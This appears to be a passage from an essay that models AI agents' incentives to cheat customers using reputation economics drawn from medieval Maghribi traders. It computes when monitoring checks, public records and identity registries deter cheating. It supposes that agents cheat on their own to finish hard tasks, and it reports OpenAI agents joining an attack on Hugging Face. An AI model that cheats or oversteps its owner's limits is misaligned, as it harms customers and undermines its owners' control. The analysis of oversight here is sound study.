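### Runs that end with the task

The trader in Palermo decided whether to cheat, kept what he stole and suffered if others found out. An AI agent may make the same decision while its owner receives the money and loses future business if others find out.

Honest work is worth 10 / (1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of continuing to the next period. This exceeds 50 only if *p* is above 0.8, or an expected career of more than five periods. For a run that ends with its task, *p* is zero. If the agent cared only about that run and could gain from cheating, it would compare 10 for honest work with 50 for cheating, and the threat of losing future business would not deter it. If the firm makes the decision and expects to stay in business, it compares 100 with 50 and tells its agent to be honest.

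Hu and colleagues list eight conditions that reputation depends on, including memory, repeated dealings and sensitivity to punishment. They think that language-model agents do not meet these conditions and that reputation therefore cannot govern such agents. They prefer rules and monitoring that restrict an agent before it acts. They trace the conditions to people having bodies that persist and suffer. Tying reputation to bodies goes too far, because a company has no body and replaces its staff, yet it can lose customers after a scandal and its owners will try to prevent one.

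An owner's fear for its reputation can work even on an agent that has no such fear. Suppose that an agent cheats on its own in 5% of periods, perhaps to complete a difficult task, and that the firm gains nothing from this. Customers always find out and leave. The firm can prevent the cheating by spending 1 a period on checks. Without checks, the business is worth

10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 69

and with them it is worth 9 / 0.1 = 90, so the firm pays for the checks. If it could change its name for nothing after each scandal, it would be worth 100 without checks, and the firm would save its money. So short runs need not undermine honesty as long as some party that lasts longer can control the agent and cannot escape its record.

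That party's control may be imperfect. OpenAI had strong reasons to avoid the attack on Hugging Face, but its agents still joined it. A firm that can't detect or prevent cheating will lose business without becoming more honest, though customers may gradually move to firms with better control.

### Records that anyone can read

Software can keep a complete record of an agent's messages and payments and send it to every customer within seconds. This removes the delay that Edwards and Ogilvie thought would have made the Maghribi system unworkable. An agent could still cheat many customers at once, but it could not go on to cheat new ones before they heard about it.

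Records also raise the chance that customers find out at all. Let *q* be the probability that they do. If they don't, the firm keeps both the 50 and its future business, so cheating is worth

50 + 90(1 − *q*)

This is less than 100 if *q* is above 4/9, or about 44%. Hu and colleagues cite a similar threshold from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's work on how cooperation evolves. People can keep helping strangers only if the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation is greater than the cost of helping divided by its benefit.

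A record of payments may still not show whether the work was good. A customer can confirm that an agent paid $900 for a part without knowing that another seller offered it for $600, or that the agent's owner also owns the more expensive seller. The merchant in Fustat had the same problem, and other traders in Palermo, who knew local prices, could help him by letter. Customers of AI agents would also need such independent reports, in addition to the agents' own logs.

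Such reports can be false. One owner can run a large number of agents that praise one another or accuse a competitor. Suppose that an honest agent has a 10% chance in each period of permanently losing its good name to a false accusation. Honest work is then worth

10 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 53

which is barely more than the 50 from cheating. At 12% it is worth about 48, and an honest firm would do better to steal before somebody slandered it. Faster news makes this worse if nobody checks the accusations, so a market that spreads reports instantly also needs a quick way to correct them. Jewish courts may have done some of this for the Maghribis. Greif himself notes that they confirmed when traders had kept their agreements and helped to define what counted as cheating.

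Gatta and colleagues discuss ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that sets up public registries of agents' identities and reputations. Anyone can create a new address at little cost, so a customer could read an agent's entire history in the registries and still not know that its owner had abandoned another name a month earlier. Even if the record exposes every theft, so that *q* is 100%, an owner who can start again under a new name in the next period still gets 140 from cheating.
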